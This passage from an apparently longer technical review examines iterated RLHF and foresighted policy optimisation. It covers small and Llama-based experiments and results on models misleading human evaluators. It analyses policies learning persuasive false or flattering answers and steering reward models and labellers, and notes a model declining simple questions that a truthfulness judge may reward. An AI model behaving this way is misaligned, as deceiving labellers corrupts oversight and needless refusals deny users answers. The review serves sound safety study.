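The lookahead correction can also make that path worse. In the quadratic example with λ = 2, full refits and a lookahead strength of 1, the reward model's slope runs 2, 1, 2, 0.5, 2.5, −0.25, whereas without the correction it converges to 1.333. The policy responds to the latest change as if it would continue, but in this example each change tends to reverse. The estimate was designed for gradient steps, which are much smaller than full refits, so the example is a warning about batch schedules more than about the paper's own experiments.

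### Tests on small reward models

In the linear simulation, ordinary training shifted outputs increasingly into the 47 useless dimensions, and true utility fell. Relaxed FPO ended close to the target. Gauthier and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the small neural reward model described in "When repeated retraining converges". Each of the 4,000 rounds had 15 policy steps and five new labelled outputs, and the reward model trained on a buffer of the 50 most recent outputs. The short-sighted policy approached the target at first and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO, again with access to U, converged. The pattern held across five random seeds.

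They also varied the reward model and the buffer while keeping the policy short-sighted. Enlarging the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Increasing the buffer from 1 output to 500 did not reliably help. With five new outputs a round, a buffer of 500 covered only the last 100 rounds. Keeping the full history, however, let ordinary training approach the optimum.

These are the paper's most useful results for a developer. Using a larger reward model and keeping all the old labels are both ordinary measures, and either one removed most of the problem in this setting, even without a policy that anticipates retraining. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the labels worked best. It also suggests that the collapse came at least as much from a reward model that was too small or forgot too much as from a policy that didn't look ahead.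 The toy experiments use a single action cost, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty would also have worked.

### The language-model test

The larger experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight candidate answers, and training made the one with the highest selection score more likely. The selection score was the reward model's score in ordinary training, and FPO added its correction to it. Gauthier and colleagues then tested each trained model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged pairs of answers without being told which model had written them.

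| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Accuracy on two general benchmarks hardly differed between the three models, so the gains did not come at an obvious cost elsewhere.

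Some of the 63.2% must come from the relaxed version's much greater access to the oracle rather than from foresight. The relaxed version consulted the oracle about all eight candidates before choosing one, whereas ordinary training consulted it only about the candidate it had already chosen.

The oracle is odd because it scores a response by how likely it is under the model that the policy started from. Its utility is 5 minus the response's average cross-entropy per token under a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with limits on extreme values. The policy started from the same model, apart from differences in numerical precision, so the relaxed correction pulls it back toward its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The judge, however, scored truthfulness. The paper doesn't compare any of the trained models with the untrained one, so relaxed FPO may have won by changing the policy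 less.

The judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements. In five of the paper's ten example questions, the relaxed model answered that it couldn't provide information or had none, even when the question only asked for the name of the United Arab Emirates. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happened, but a model that declines more often would do well under such instructions.

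The lookahead result is cleaner because that version uses the oracle only for the reward model's labels, as ordinary training does. On the training candidates, its estimate of whether the reward model was overconfident agreed in sign with the oracle 92.7% of the time, and it changed the selected answer in 224 of 500 rounds. However, 46% of the test comparisons were ties, and the reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided (a two-sided test would give about 0.057). On the 59 questions classed as adversarial, the lookahead model won 21 and lost 17, which is no evidence of a difference.

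All training used one random seed, 42, so the p-values measure variation between questions, not between training runs. Training responses had at most 32 tokens, and each model received only 125 updates because gradients were accumulated over four prompts. The pipeline ran on a laptop in about ten hours, and Gauthier and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Their results make foresight worth testing at a larger scale, with a separate oracle, an untrained baseline and several seeds.

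### When labellers can be fooled

The argument that a foresighted policy is self-correcting requires truthful labels. If labellers report V instead of U, then V replaces U everywhere in the derivation, and the foresighted policy maximises V minus its cost. It avoids responses that the reward model overrates relative to the labels and seeks out those that the model underrates.

Suppose a reward model scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a persuasive but false answer at 0.5. Labellers would rate the honest answer 1.0 and the false one 1.2, because it fools them. A short-sighted policy with a very small λ writes the honest answer, and the labels match its score. If the refit leaves other scores unchanged, the policy keeps writing the honest answer and labellers never see the false one. A foresighted policy writes the false answer, because it accounts for the refit raising that answer's score to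 1.2 once it has been labelled.

If the second answer were excellent and worth 1.2, the same calculation would favor it despite the reward model's mistake. Foresight thus helps with underrated answers that the policy would never try under ordinary retraining, but it can't distinguish the excellent ones from the deceptive ones, because the calculation uses only the labels. The lookahead version would miss both answers, since the reward model's score for them hasn't changed.

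Gauthier and colleagues call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model toward overestimating its answers. By their own derivation, this is true only if the labels reward flattery. With truthful labels, retraining the reward model would lower the score of a flattering answer, so a policy that anticipated the retraining would have less reason to flatter.

The copying summarisers in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment showed that labels can be wrong, but it is harder to establish that training makes a policy better at fooling people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. After training, approval rose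 by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three setups, but correctness barely changed. On items that both the original and the trained model got wrong, evaluators approved 47.9% of the trained model's programs, compared with 29.6% of the original model's. For answers to questions, the approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

Wen and colleagues never refitted the reward, so their policies could not influence a refit. Their experiment bears on whether policies can mislead the people who label their outputs, and the next round of a retraining loop would train its reward model on labels like these. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

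A later post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the size of the effect. They found major bugs in the code that they say made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploits. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The incentive therefore seems real, but the original experiment is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary RLHF produces the behaviour.

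### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

A policy with a longer horizon could also gain by changing the people who label its outputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, discuss a news recommender that can improve its click predictions either by predicting better or by shifting its audience toward users who are easier to predict. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learning algorithm would discover it with enough capacity and training. In these terms, the incentive to steer the reward model is present in iterated RLHF, but ordinary training does not reveal it, while FPO does so on purpose.

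Hiding an incentive from an agent is less reliable than it sounds. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although their individual objectives had not changed. This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, and so collects a higher reward. Even without an outer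 loop, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs.

In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners don't pick up the incentive. The remedy tested was to move learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

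RLHF developers often have an outer loop too. If a developer runs several configurations through several refits and keeps the one with the highest final reward-model score, that selection acts over a longer horizon than the training of any one policy. It could favour policies that steer the reward model, even if nothing in the training code rewards steering. This is an extrapolation, because Krueger and colleagues did not study language models. A developer could reduce the risk by using independent labels instead of reward-model scores to choose between configurations.

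### Performative reinforcement learning

Stable and optimal solutions can also differ in reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Mandal and colleagues, studies environments whose dynamics and rewards depend on the policy in use. Let V(π, π′) be the total reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that π produces. As in performative prediction, a stable policy π_S is the best policy for the environment it creates, so it maximises V(π_S, π′) over π′, while an optimal policy maximises V(π, π).

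Mandal and colleagues use a small example to show that the optimal policy can get more reward than a stable one whenever the environment responds to the policy, even slightly.

It isn't obvious that a stable policy exists, because total reward is not a convex function of the policy's parameters. According to *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024), Mandal and colleagues got around this by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. A stable occupancy measure does exist. Most later research has also aimed at stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing methods all use repeated retraining to reach a stable but suboptimal policy, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Basu and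 colleagues similarly found that standard algorithms reach stability instead of optimality, which Gauthier and colleagues cite as a parallel to their own finding.

Iterated RLHF fits these definitions if we treat the refitted reward model as the part of the environment that responds. The short-sighted loop's resting point is then a performatively stable policy, and the policy-first Stackelberg solution is a performatively optimal one. This optimum differs from the one in "Stable reward models and the best reward model", where the reward model was optimised for accurate prediction. In the quadratic example at λ = 2, the performatively optimal policy is y = 1/2, while the only useful reward model with zero performative risk is φ = 4/3, which produces y = 2/3.

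The two settings also differ in what the reward means. In performative reinforcement learning, the reward that changes with the policy is the true objective, so the optimal policy is the right goal by definition. In RLHF, the reward is a learned score minus a KL penalty, and the policy that maximizes it can serve users worse than the stable policy.
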